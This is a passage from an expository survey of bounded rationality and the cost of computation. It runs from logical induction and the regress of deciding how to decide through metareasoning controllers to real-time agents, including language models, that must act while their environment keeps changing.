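An agent deciding when to stop thinking has to weigh the time it uses, but the days in logical induction are only numbered steps. The algorithm takes as long as it needs to set each day's prices, and nothing is lost while it runs. The player with 10 points at stake also can't direct the algorithm to work on N and leave Goldbach's conjecture for later. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, saying it "does not 'think about what to think about'". A logical inductor could supply the probabilities in Russell and Wefald's formula, but the player would still have to work out the time cost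 and choose which computation to do.

### Learning which promises to believe

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of beliefs. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent chooses in round t between a sure amount x and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. Computing that digit soon becomes infeasible. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it should value each at 1/2 and choose the digit only when x is smaller. If x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this earns 0.625 per round on average, while always choosing the digit or always choosing x earns 0.5.

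The agent may be unsure of anything that affects its reward, and it needs no probabilities. In each round, it makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
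- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and in these tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the π example, one hypothesis recommends taking x and promises x. Taking x always yields x, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting this hypothesis, and from some round on its estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.45. In tests the digit earns 0.5 on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.45 too, and the same holds for any promise below 1/2. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for the digit falls short by 0.3 per test on average, or about 30 after a hundred tests, and the agent may go on rejecting it. So the estimate ends up at no less than the larger of x and 1/2. Since the estimates can't exceed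 the rewards on average, the agent must earn that much, which it can only do by taking x when x is above 1/2 and the digit when x is below 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If in every round some option that the agent can easily identify guarantees a given reward, a BRIA earns at least that much on average in the long run. If the payoffs of these options are unpredictable, it earns at least their average payoff in the long run.

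"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" constructs a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) by running an auction in each round. Each hypothesis can bid up to its current wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that keep bidding too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again, so the agent never stops testing them. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to at most g(t) in round t, the whole agent takes g(t) · q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Except in trivial cases, no BRIA for all hypotheses that run in time g(t) can itself run in time g(t), so the agent needs more computation than the hypotheses it judges.

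Oesterheld and colleagues say that bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, whereas they can build a BRIA for very general sets of hypotheses. But a BRIA behaves sensibly only in the limit and may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. In their theory, the reward depends on the option chosen and not on how long the agent took to choose it, and the designer fixes the computing time in advance through the set of hypotheses. Since a BRIA aims only at the current round's reward, it has no reason to save computation for a harder decision later.

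### Good's theorem and free thoughts

Good's principle is based on his 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible answers to a question, and A₁, A₂ and so on the available acts. An agent that learns the answer first can pick the best act for each answer. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them. So

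Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

where EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act Aⱼ given answer Eₖ.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability, that it conditions them on an answer it learns for certain, and that it then takes the act with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that asking the question doesn't change the available acts, their utilities, or the state of the world. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the result also holds when the agent learns something without becoming certain of it. This helps apply the result to thinking, which often ends in a better estimate instead of a definite answer.

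The theorem applies to thoughts if the Eₖ are the possible results of a calculation. For a logically omniscient agent, one result has probability 1, so the two sides are equal and free extra thinking has no value. The player has dynamic probabilities, so she can gain from it. If she answers "not prime" at once, she expects 9.78 points. If she first tries every prime up to a million, she has a 95.9 per cent chance of finding a factor and being sure of 10 points. If she finds none, she will say "prime" and have a 53 per cent chance of being right. Her expected score is then 9.81, a gain of about 0.02. With N itself, the extra thinking turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the theorem only concerns what she can expect beforehand.

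The calculation works because her estimates are consistent with each other. Multiplying the 4.1 per cent chance of finding no factor by 53 per cent gives the 1 in 46 she started with. An agent whose estimates are not consistent in this way, such as a reasoning model that abandons correct answers, may do worse by thinking even when thinking uses no time or resources. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones, which partly meets the premise, though again only in the long run.

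Other premises fail because thinking happens in the world and can change it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. If the prize falls from 10 points to 9.9 while the player is dividing, the utilities of her acts change as she thinks. She can expect only 9.71 points if she thinks first, so she should answer at once.

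A faster computer would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the person offering the prize withdrew it as soon as he saw her start to calculate, because he took her for an expert. Even a calculation that took no time would then leave her with nothing.

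## The cost of deciding how long to think

Before the player tried every prime up to a million, she worked out that doing so would raise her expected score by about 0.02 points. This calculation also took time, because she had to estimate how common primes are among numbers of that size and how often a composite number has no small factor. If the prize shrank in the meantime, she could lose more than the 0.02 points she hoped to gain. Perhaps she should first have considered whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would have taken time too.

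Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, opens with a question that the statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967. Could the theory of expected utility allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The paradox he feared can take the form of an infinite regress, with four premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the agent made it in the best way, counting the cost of choosing.
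2. An agent chooses in the best way only if it has rationally chosen that way of choosing.
3. Each choice of a way of choosing takes further computation, which has its own cost.
4. No agent can finish an infinite series of choices before it acts.

A rational move would then need a rationally chosen method, which would itself need a rationally chosen method, and so on, so no agent could choose rationally. Yet people do stop deliberating, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. The philosopher Holly Smith asks in the subtitle of her 1991 chapter, *Deciding How to Decide*, whether there is a regress problem at all. Anyone who thinks there isn't has to reject at least one of the premises.

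### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory treats a chain of decisions as one choice of a plan. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A full plan also covers what to do if the omelette is spoiled, so "break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, including one with toast as the fallback and another with breakfast at a restaurant.

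The "Look before you leap" principle in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), taken to its extreme, would have a person choose a policy now for the rest of her life, in every detail. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it. He thinks people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

Savage keeps the principle but applies it only to "small worlds", simplified problems with few possibilities. He can't give general criteria for choosing a small world, and suspects that the choice depends on judgement and experience. In effect, he rejects the premise that an agent must choose its way of choosing by the same standard as its actions. This lets the cook in his omelette example act, but the theory leaves out an important part of the decision, which is choosing what possibilities to consider. If a chess player considers three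 moves and the winning move is a fourth, she may choose perfectly among the three, and Savage's theory has no criterion for including the fourth.

### Regresses that settle

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. Planning is an act too, so it would need earlier planning. Ryle thought the regress was enough to refute the view. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, disagrees because an infinite regress can be harmless. For example, game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that, and so on forever. This assumption is harmless because they can state it without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, every further level recommends the same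 decision, and vicious if it never settles.

He examines optimisation with a simple version of a model he built with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm chooses its output according to the wage rate, and pays programmers the same wage to work out the best output. At level 1, the firm looks for the rule with the highest profit and ignores what the programmers cost. At level 2, it looks for the rule that maximises

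U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁)

where e is the wage, r₁ is a rule that gives an output for each wage, U is the profit, and C₁ is the cost of using the rule. But the level 2 calculation also has a cost, which the firm counts only at level 3. No level counts its own cost.

Mongin assumes that a rule costs more the more different outputs it can give. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one. Level 2 replaces the original rule with the cheaper "always produce 100" when the wage is low and "always produce 60" when it is high. This choice also has two possible results, so level 3 replaces it with something cheaper, and the replacements never end. Mongin proves that under his assumption the regress settles only if the original rule gives the same output at every wage. He concludes that optimising can be irrational, though he presents this as an argument, not an impossibility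 theorem.

The failure is limited, because if all the one-output rules cost the same, the firm produces 100 units at the low wage at every level and only its method changes. Mongin also grants that the regress would look completely different if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level at once.

Mongin points out that other ways of deciding do end the regress. A firm could optimise up to some level and, above that, always keep the rule from the level below. This may be very inefficient, but it works by rejecting the premise that a rational agent must choose in the best way. Mongin doesn't think defenders of optimisation can escape the problem by replying that people reason through only a few levels anyway. If people stop optimising at level three, they aren't really optimisers, and if they go on optimising without knowing it, the theorist has to specify costs for all the higher levels.

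### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman keeps the requirement that agents choose what seems best to them, but he rejects the idea that the agent has to work through the levels. He treats the levels as steps the economist takes in constructing a model.

In Lipman's example, someone can take $100 or a gamble that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Someone who knows that only about one in 1,150 numbers of this size is prime would take the gamble at once. Someone who thinks the chances are even would value both options at $100 and have a reason to test the number. Lipman represents such opinions by a set of states the agent considers possible, even if some of them are logically impossible.

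Let D₀ be the available actions and S₀ the agent's uncertainty about which is best. Write D(S) for all the procedures that learn something about the uncertainty S before acting, together with the actions themselves. The next set of options is D₁ = D(S₀), which includes testing the number first. But the agent may not know how long the test takes or whether her computer can run it. This adds new uncertainty S₁, and so new options D₂ = D(S₀, S₁), such as reading a book on algorithms before choosing a test. The regress stops if there is a set of options D\* with

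D\* = D(S\*)

where S\* contains all the agent's uncertainty about the options in D\*. Such a set is a fixed point, because every way of reducing the uncertainty is already among the options.

The options may not stop growing at any of the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. A procedure could compute something about S₀, then S₁, then S₂, without end. No Dₙ contains it, because it uses uncertainty from levels above n, but an agent with all the levels available could follow it. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and continues through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that the options stop growing at some level.

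The proof's two main conditions are that adding options doesn't change how good the old ones seem to the agent, and that there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty one computation can draw on. Without such a limit, there would be too many procedures for any set of states to cover. Lipman then finds a level so high that no procedure has enough possible histories (sequences of computations and results) to reach it from below.

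A real machine needs only the ordinary series of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and draws on a fixed finite number of levels, and the number of steps is bounded. Lipman notes that the number of steps must be bounded if the agent has finite time and every computation takes at least some minimum time.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to construct one from the facts of a problem. No procedure in D\* can remove the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so some uncertainty always remains. Lipman assumes that the agent picks the option in D\* that seems best to it, which he argues is the only sensible assumption. This removes the inconsistency from models of limited rationality, but it doesn't show anyone how to think well. For example, a chess player who wrongly believes that analysis never helps would move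 at once in every position and still count as choosing optimally.

### Justification and cost

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that agents with limited abilities don't face anything like these endless hierarchies. He says the cost of solving the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits soon shrink.

An infinite regress of decisions about whether to think can take a finite amount of time. Suppose a search takes 400 milliseconds, deciding whether to run it takes 2, deciding whether to make that decision takes 0.01, and each further level takes 1/200 as long as the one below. Infinitely many levels would take just over 402 milliseconds in total. If each level took as long as the one below, the total would grow without limit, and the agent would have to stop after a few levels.

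Speeding up each level of deliberation doesn't help if the problem is justification. If a choice can be justified only by a justified choice above it, no level has a justification of its own to pass down. To answer this objection, one must deny that choices depend on higher choices for their justification.

Thorstad proposes assessing an answer separately from the policy that produced it, which he calls level separation. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that they have some sense that they may be wrong. But checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so even a good policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. The policy can therefore be rational while the answer is not. On this view, a player's move can be justified without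 first justifying how she found it.

### A controller that takes two milliseconds

An agent can use a quick rule to decide how long to think, and spend no time choosing the rule. Suppose a game program can play its first idea at once or search for 400 milliseconds, and a controller takes 2 milliseconds to decide whether to search. Compared with always searching, the controller saves time if it prevents a needless search in more than one of every 200 positions.

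But the controller can also make mistakes. Suppose each millisecond of delay lowers the score by 0.01 points, so a search lowers it by 4 points and the controller by 0.02. Searching improves the move by 10 points in a sharp position and by nothing in a quiet one. The table gives the average value per move, compared with always playing the first idea immediately.

| Positions | Always search | Controller that is always right | Controller that is wrong one time in ten |
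|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 is sharp | −2.00 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| 499 in 500 are sharp | 5.98 | 5.97 | 5.37 |

When one position in five is sharp, even the unreliable controller does better than always searching or never searching. When nearly all positions are sharp, a perfect controller lowers the average slightly, because avoiding one search in 500 doesn't make up for the 2 milliseconds the controller takes on every move. The unreliable controller lowers the average by 0.61 points, almost entirely because it skips searches the program needed.

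In the example, one position in five is sharp, so no way of deciding when to search can average more than 1.20 points. All the levels a designer might add above the unreliable controller can therefore gain at most 0.46 points in total, and those above the perfect controller at most 0.02. The designer can stop adding levels when running another would lose more points than it could gain.

The controller also has to run rarely. If it ran before each of the search's 400 one-millisecond steps, it would add 800 milliseconds and triple the time spent on the move. Someone also has to find a good rule for the controller to follow. Chess programs use rules to limit how far they look ahead. Russell and Subramanian describe these rules as useful engineering expedients, but see no reason to suppose that such approximations are optimal.

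### Preparing the rule in advance

Before the agent needs a rule for how long to think, a designer can work it out, so not every choice of a method takes further computation, at least at the moment of decision. Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a general way of precompiling parts of metareasoning, which is computation about which computations to do. Callaway and colleagues' program learned its weights on practice problems, and game programs can learn a policy that sets their search budgets.

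Practice also takes time. Suppose the controller in the example learns from 10,000 positions and the designer has the program search each one in full. This takes 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes. At the penalty rate for delay during a game, that is a loss of 40,000 points. If this produces the unreliable controller, which gains 0.74 points per move when one position in five is sharp, the program makes up the loss after about 54,000 moves. Practice overnight on an idle computer would probably do less harm than delay during a game, so the true number may be much lower. But someone who faces a certain kind of decision only once never makes up the loss.

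A prepared rule can also go out of date. If the program starts meeting opponents who make nearly every position sharp, the unreliable controller does worse than always searching. The program can detect this only by sometimes searching when the controller would skip it, and each of those searches deducts 4 points.

### Choosing among programs

Russell and Subramanian propose optimising over whole programs instead of single deliberations. They object that metalevel rationality picks the best option for each decision from the set of all possible deliberations, including ones that the agent could identify only by a very long calculation. If the standard concerns only one decision, they also find it hard to see how an agent could justify anything less than the best deliberation, even when finding it would take far too long.

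Bounded optimality compares programs that the machine can run, and each program's score already includes the time it spends managing its own thinking. No further level is needed to count that time, unlike in Mongin's model, where the cost of each level is counted only at the next. The best program may have several controllers or none.

The best program may include the unreliable controller, just as the best chess program may include a crude rule for cutting off a search, even though the controller loses 6 points in each sharp position where it skips the search. Russell and Subramanian say that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality agree if a designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

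Bounded optimality also doesn't require an agent to have chosen its own way of choosing. An insect that never chose its reflexes could still be bounded-optimal if they were the best its nervous system could produce in its surroundings. So the regress of justification doesn't arise for the agent.

The problem can still arise for the designer, who has to decide how long to look for a better program. But she can spread that work over many decisions, as with the mail sorter. If the program will make a million moves, an improvement of 0.01 points per move is worth 10,000 points, enough to offset about 17 minutes of computing at the penalty rate for delay. If it will make only a hundred moves, the same improvement offsets a tenth of a second.

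## Environments that keep moving while the agent thinks

The search controller in the last example lost 0.01 points for every millisecond of delay, whatever was happening in the game. Few real delays cause such a regular loss. An environment is real-time if its state keeps changing, or its clock keeps running, while the agent computes. In such an environment, the loss from a delay depends on what happens during it. A driver who thinks for two seconds loses almost nothing on an empty road, but may crash if a lorry is pulling out.

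### Two loops

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write the usual loop and the real-time loop as two short programs. In the usual loop, which they call synchronous, the environment waits until the agent returns an action. In the real-time loop, as in Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment moves on at fixed intervals, here of length Δ:

1. The agent receives the state sₜ and starts to compute.
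2. The interval Δ passes.
3. If an action is ready, the environment applies it. If not, the environment applies a null action.
4. The environment moves to sₜ₊₁ and the next interval begins, even if the agent is still computing.

If Δ is longer than the agent ever needs, the two loops behave the same way. As Δ shrinks, more steps pass with the null action.

The effect of a null action depends on the environment. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on three games, each with its own default action. In Snake the default is to keep moving in the same direction, so a player who does nothing eventually hits a wall. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, the default is to stand still while the other cook carries on. Riemer and colleagues describe the default as a policy, β, which picks an action whenever the agent has none ready. If the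 agent is ready on only one step in ten, β controls the other nine, and the agent's success depends largely on a policy it can't change.

### Why a price on thinking is not enough

A designer could keep the synchronous loop and subtract a penalty from the reward for each moment of thought, as Russell and Wefald do with their time cost. A single penalty per second failed in the motorway exit example, and the next example shows why a separate penalty for each situation doesn't solve the problem either.

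A frog has to cross a road. If it jumps at once, it picks a safe path six times in ten. If it thinks for two ticks first, it picks a safe path nine times in ten, provided the traffic hasn't changed in the meantime. The table gives its chance of success in three situations. In the middle column, the traffic stands still and the designer subtracts a penalty c for each tick of thought.

| Situation | Jump at once | Think for two ticks, traffic frozen | Think for two ticks, traffic moving |
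|---|---|---|---|
| On the verge, steady traffic | 0.6 | 0.9 − 2c | 0.9 |
| In a lane, car two ticks away | 0.6 | 0.9 − 2c | 0 |
| Behind a lorry that leaves in two ticks | 0.1 | 0.1 − 2c | 0.9 |

When the traffic is moving, the frog should think while it is on the verge and jump when it is in the lane. A fixed penalty c for thinking makes thinking the better choice on the verge only if c is below 0.15, and jumping the better choice in the lane only if c is above 0.15, so no fixed penalty gives both answers. Behind the lorry, delay helps, so the penalty would have to be negative.

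The designer could vary the penalty for thinking by situation, with none on the verge, 0.45 per tick in the lane, and a bonus of 0.4 per tick behind the lorry. But to find these numbers she has to work out what the traffic will do while the frog thinks, so she needs a model of the moving environment anyway. And after the frog had thought for two ticks in the lane and lost 0.9, the car in the penalty model would still be two ticks away, and the frog could think again.

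A fixed penalty for each second of thinking works well when every second does the same harm, or when thinking uses up something outside the game, such as electricity. Muppidi and colleagues study a setting where longer thinking changes the state in which the agent eventually acts, and they contrast it with language-model research that applies an external penalty to long reasoning.

### Actions that are still on their way

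The simplest real-time model gives the agent exactly one time step to choose its action. Ramstedt and Pal write it as

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

Here the environment moves from s to s′ under the action a, which the agent chose one step earlier. During the same step the agent chooses a′, which will take effect in s′, a state it has not yet seen. In the turn-based formula, by contrast, the action takes effect in the state the agent saw.

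The policy now needs both s and a as input. If a robot arm is two centimetres from a cup and a command to move two centimetres is already on its way, a policy that receives only the arm's position will issue another two-centimetre command, and the arm will knock the cup over.

Ramstedt and Pal prove that adding the pending action to the state turns a real-time environment into an ordinary MDP. An agent that interacts with this MDP turn by turn gets the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, as it would by interacting with the original environment in real time, so existing methods still apply. A designer can also represent a turn-based environment such as chess in the real-time model by adding a marker to the state for whose turn it is.

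Existing algorithms may still learn badly. Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm for continuous control, did worse in real-time versions of standard control tasks than in the turn-based versions. In the real-time versions, a new action has no effect on the current reward or the next state, only on the step after that. The algorithm had to learn this from experience, although the designer knew it beforehand. Ramstedt and Pal built this knowledge into a new algorithm, which outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both kinds of environment.

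An agent that needs more than one step to choose an action has to split its computation into stages, or the designer has to use a longer delay. Ramstedt and Pal's model is equivalent to an MDP with a constant delay of one step, and other researchers have studied constant delays of K steps. If an agent issues an action at every step and each takes K steps to arrive, the state has to list the K actions still on their way. With six possible actions and a delay of four steps, the list multiplies the number of states by 6⁴, or 1,296.

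### Several copies of a slow network

Riemer and colleagues study a problem that longer delays bring with them. Large neural networks are slow to choose an action, and an agent that finishes one choice before it starts the next acts rarely. They measure the damage as regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with one that takes the best action at every step. They split it into three parts:

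- the loss from learning and exploring, which also occurs when the environment waits
- the loss from inaction, on steps when the default policy acts
- the loss from delay, because each action responds to an old state

A Game Boy runs at about 60 frames per second. Suppose a network needs ten frames to choose an action. If it finishes each choice before starting the next, it acts six times a second, and a default policy acts in the other 54 frames. In the worst case, the default action is always bad, and the loss per second from those frames never shrinks, however much the network learns.

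Riemer and colleagues run ten copies of the network, starting each copy one frame after the previous one, so that an action is ready for every frame. If they all started together, their actions would arrive in the same frame and nine would be wasted. In experiments, the number of copies needed to avoid inaction grew roughly in proportion to the time the network took to produce an action.

The copies don't reduce the delay, since each action still responds to a picture ten frames old. The delay does less harm when the environment is more predictable. Riemer and colleagues define p as the probability of the most likely next state, in the situation where that probability is lowest. Their lower bound on the worst-case loss per decision grows with 1 − pⁿ, where n is the delay in steps. If the environment is deterministic, p is 1 and the delay does no harm. With a delay of ten steps, 1 − pⁿ is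 0.10 if p is 0.99 and 0.65 if p is 0.9.

In Tetris, networks of a million parameters or more played no better than chance when they made one decision at a time, while staggered copies of much larger networks did far better. The staggered agents beat human scores despite a long delay in the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, but they struggled to stay at human level in Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly.

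The method uses extra hardware to make up for lost time. Riemer and colleagues gave every copy its own processor core, and they say they studied what is possible with ideal hardware, not how to make the best use of limited hardware. Copies sharing a single processor would each take longer.

### An agent that chooses its own delay

In all these models, the designer or the hardware sets the delay. Muppidi and colleagues instead let the agent choose it at each decision. In their agent, a neural network takes about two milliseconds to suggest an action in the game. A Monte Carlo tree search, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, then improves the network's suggestions by simulating what might follow. A second, smaller network, which they call the gate, sets the length of the next search, from one to four frames.

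Suppose the gate chooses three frames. For the first two, the agent plays the quick network's suggestions while the search runs in the background with 32 simulations per frame. On the third frame, the agent plays the action the search has found after 96 simulations, and the gate chooses again. The search begins by simulating the two quick actions, so it plans from the state the game will be in when the agent uses its result. This requires an exact simulator of the game.

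The gate learns from the score alone. The value of a state s satisfies

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(s₍ₖ₎)]

where k is the number of frames the gate chooses, r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards during those frames, s₍ₖ₎ is the state after them, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The equation contains no charge for thinking. If a ghost catches Pac-Man during a four-frame search, the loss shows up in the rewards and in s₍ₖ₎. One pass through the gate takes far less time than a search, so the regress of deciding how long to think does little harm here.

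Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner, froze it, and then trained the gate on top of it. They compared the resulting agent with agents that always used the same search budget. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, two board games with a clock, they also compared it with hand-written rules for using the clock.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Best hand-written rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2149 | – | 2370 |
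| Tetris | 27.6 | – | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | – | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, every agent averaged 32 simulations per frame, so the gate did better by timing its searches well. In Pac-Man it learned to choose one-frame searches when a ghost was close and four-frame searches when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it learned to react quickly on a nearly empty board, where almost any placement is good enough, and to search for longer on a crowded one.

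In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while the player thinks, but each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the quick network plays the remaining moves. With only 300 ticks, the gate mostly selected the shortest search, while with 4,100 it selected longer ones much more often. A tick is worth more to a player who has few left, and a fixed penalty per tick would not reflect this.

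The Tetris result calls for some caution. While choosing a base planner, Muppidi and colleagues also ran tests with fixed delays, and the planner they chose scored 69.0 with four-frame searches of 128 simulations. The four-frame fixed budget in their main comparison allows the same amount of search, yet no fixed budget there scored above 27.6. The two figures may not be comparable, because 69.0 is the best result from a sweep over settings, but the gap between them is larger than the gain from the gate.

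A test on real hardware supports the model. One graphics processor ran the game without pausing while another ran the search. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation without retraining, but the slowest type of processor often missed its deadlines at the highest frame rates.

### Options that expire during planning

In Pac-Man, a gate can learn from thousands of frames which delays are harmful, but a planner that faces a problem only once has to reason from the deadlines it knows about. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) belongs to a line of research on this kind of planning. It cites *Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks* (2018), by Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, and *Allocating Planning Effort When Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues.

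Suppose a delivery robot has two possible routes and needs three minutes to check each one. The cycle path works with probability 0.8, and the robot must set off within six minutes to use it. The tram route works with probability 0.5, and the tram leaves in four minutes. If the robot checks the cycle path first because it is more likely to work, it succeeds with probability 0.8. If the cycle path fails, the robot can't finish checking the tram route until minute six, two minutes after the tram has left. If it checks the tram route first, it still has time to check the cycle path, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

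If a tram leaves in two minutes and planning a route that uses it takes three, the robot should drop that route at once, even if it would otherwise be likely to work. A planner that treats planning as instantaneous could take the three minutes anyway and return a plan that starts with boarding a tram that has already left.

The robot may also start to move before it has a complete plan. If both routes begin with a ride in the lift, it can plan on the way down and lose nothing, but if only the tram route does, the ride may use up time it needs for the cycle path. Muppidi and colleagues' agent has the same problem when it plays quick actions during a search, since a poor quick action can spoil the position the search is planning for.

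### Language models under time pressure

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test environment for agents that run on language models. They measure time in tokens, so the game advances one step each time the model has generated a set number of them. The games include Snake, Overcooked and Freeway, in which the player crosses a road. All scores run from 0 to 1.

One experiment compared two kinds of game-playing agent, both built on DeepSeek models. The reactive agent uses a model that answers without long reasoning, and it produces an action within every step. The planning agent uses a reasoning model, which may think for several steps of the game before returning a sequence of actions. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank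 from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In one game of Snake, the planning agent was still reasoning about where the snake had been several steps earlier, and its plan ran the snake into a wall.

Cutting the reasoning model off at the end of each step didn't help. Its truncated traces usually contained no usable action, making it a poor anytime algorithm, so it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent.

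Wen and colleagues then combined the two in a system called AgileThinker. One model plans continuously. Near the end of each step, a second model looks at the current state, reads what the first has written so far, and chooses an action. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard games and 0.58 at 4,000 tokens per step. It also generates more tokens than either agent alone, since both models run during the last part of each step. If the second model runs for the last 2,000 tokens of an 8,000-token step, the total can reach 10,000, so part of AgileThinker's advantage may come from extra computation.

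The agents above learned their habits in training where thinking took no time. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of such training in *Engagement Process*, using a small experiment without a language model. Each task has a deadline and a difficulty level, and the agent chooses one of five modes of deliberation. Slower modes succeed more often. Li and colleagues trained one agent with deliberation taking no time and another with the clock running, then tested both with the clock running.

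| Result with the clock running | Trained with free thinking | Trained with the clock running |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the slowest mode | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| Missed the deadline | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeded | 16.1% | 46.7% |

The first agent had learned sensible behaviour for its training environment, where the slowest mode was the most accurate and had no drawback. It did even worse on a series of tasks with deadlines on a shared clock, timing out in 88.9 per cent of cases because the time it spent on early tasks made it late for later ones.

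Li and colleagues propose a general model in which actions and observations no longer come in pairs. At each tick, the agent may start one action, several or none, and observations arrive whenever the environment produces them. They grant that an ordinary model with a large enough state could represent the same situations, but recommend theirs because it makes the timing explicit. In one test, an assistant wrote a long document while emails with deadlines came in. It missed 53 per cent of the deadlines when it saw new emails only after finishing its current piece of writing, 44 per cent when it checked for them regularly, and 31 per cent when each email interrupted the writing. The document was almost equally complete in every case.

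They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems that came with a token budget, and rewarded it only for correct answers within the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered 73 per cent of problems correctly in time. The same model trained for correctness alone did so on 28 per cent, although it was slightly more accurate without the limit. The budget acts as a deadline, but the problem stays the same while the model works, so this test doesn't show whether a model can cope with a changing situation.

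Schneider and colleagues did test that. They trained a language model of 4 billion parameters on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and they let the game advance every 50 to 400 tokens. Their method has three parts:

- The model trains in the real-time loop, so it experiences the results of its own delays.
- Each new state of the game enters the model's context while it is still reasoning, so that it can revise its thinking.
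- Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step, and the time per step shrinks gradually.

When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained in the synchronous loop lost at least 97 per cent of its reward. A model trained with the new method lost 18 per cent on training tasks and 31 per cent on unseen tasks. A model trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning per step lost 43 and 54 per cent, respectively.

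Schneider and colleagues sorted the failures in Frogger by cause. They attributed a failure to inaction if a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking, and to bad reasoning if the frog jumped in front of a car. The table shows the results on a Frogger task not used in training.

| Training method | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | Failed through inaction at 50 | Failed through bad reasoning at 50 |
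|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| New method | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The synchronous model never made a bad jump, but it didn't win at 50 tokens. The capped model always moved in time, but its moves were usually bad. With 400 tokens per step, the capped model did slightly better than the new method, so learning when to think matters mainly when time is short.

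The relative importance of the three parts also depends on the time available. On the Snake tasks from training, at 50 tokens per step, the synchronous model scored 0.02. Real-time training raised this to 0.55, the new observations to 0.60, and the gradual speeding up to 0.85. At 200 tokens, the new observations raised the score much more, from 0.56 to 0.94, presumably because the model had enough time to use them. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual speeding up requires control over the environment's pace, and nobody can control the pace of real traffic. They tested one small model on two simple games, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger models or harder tasks.

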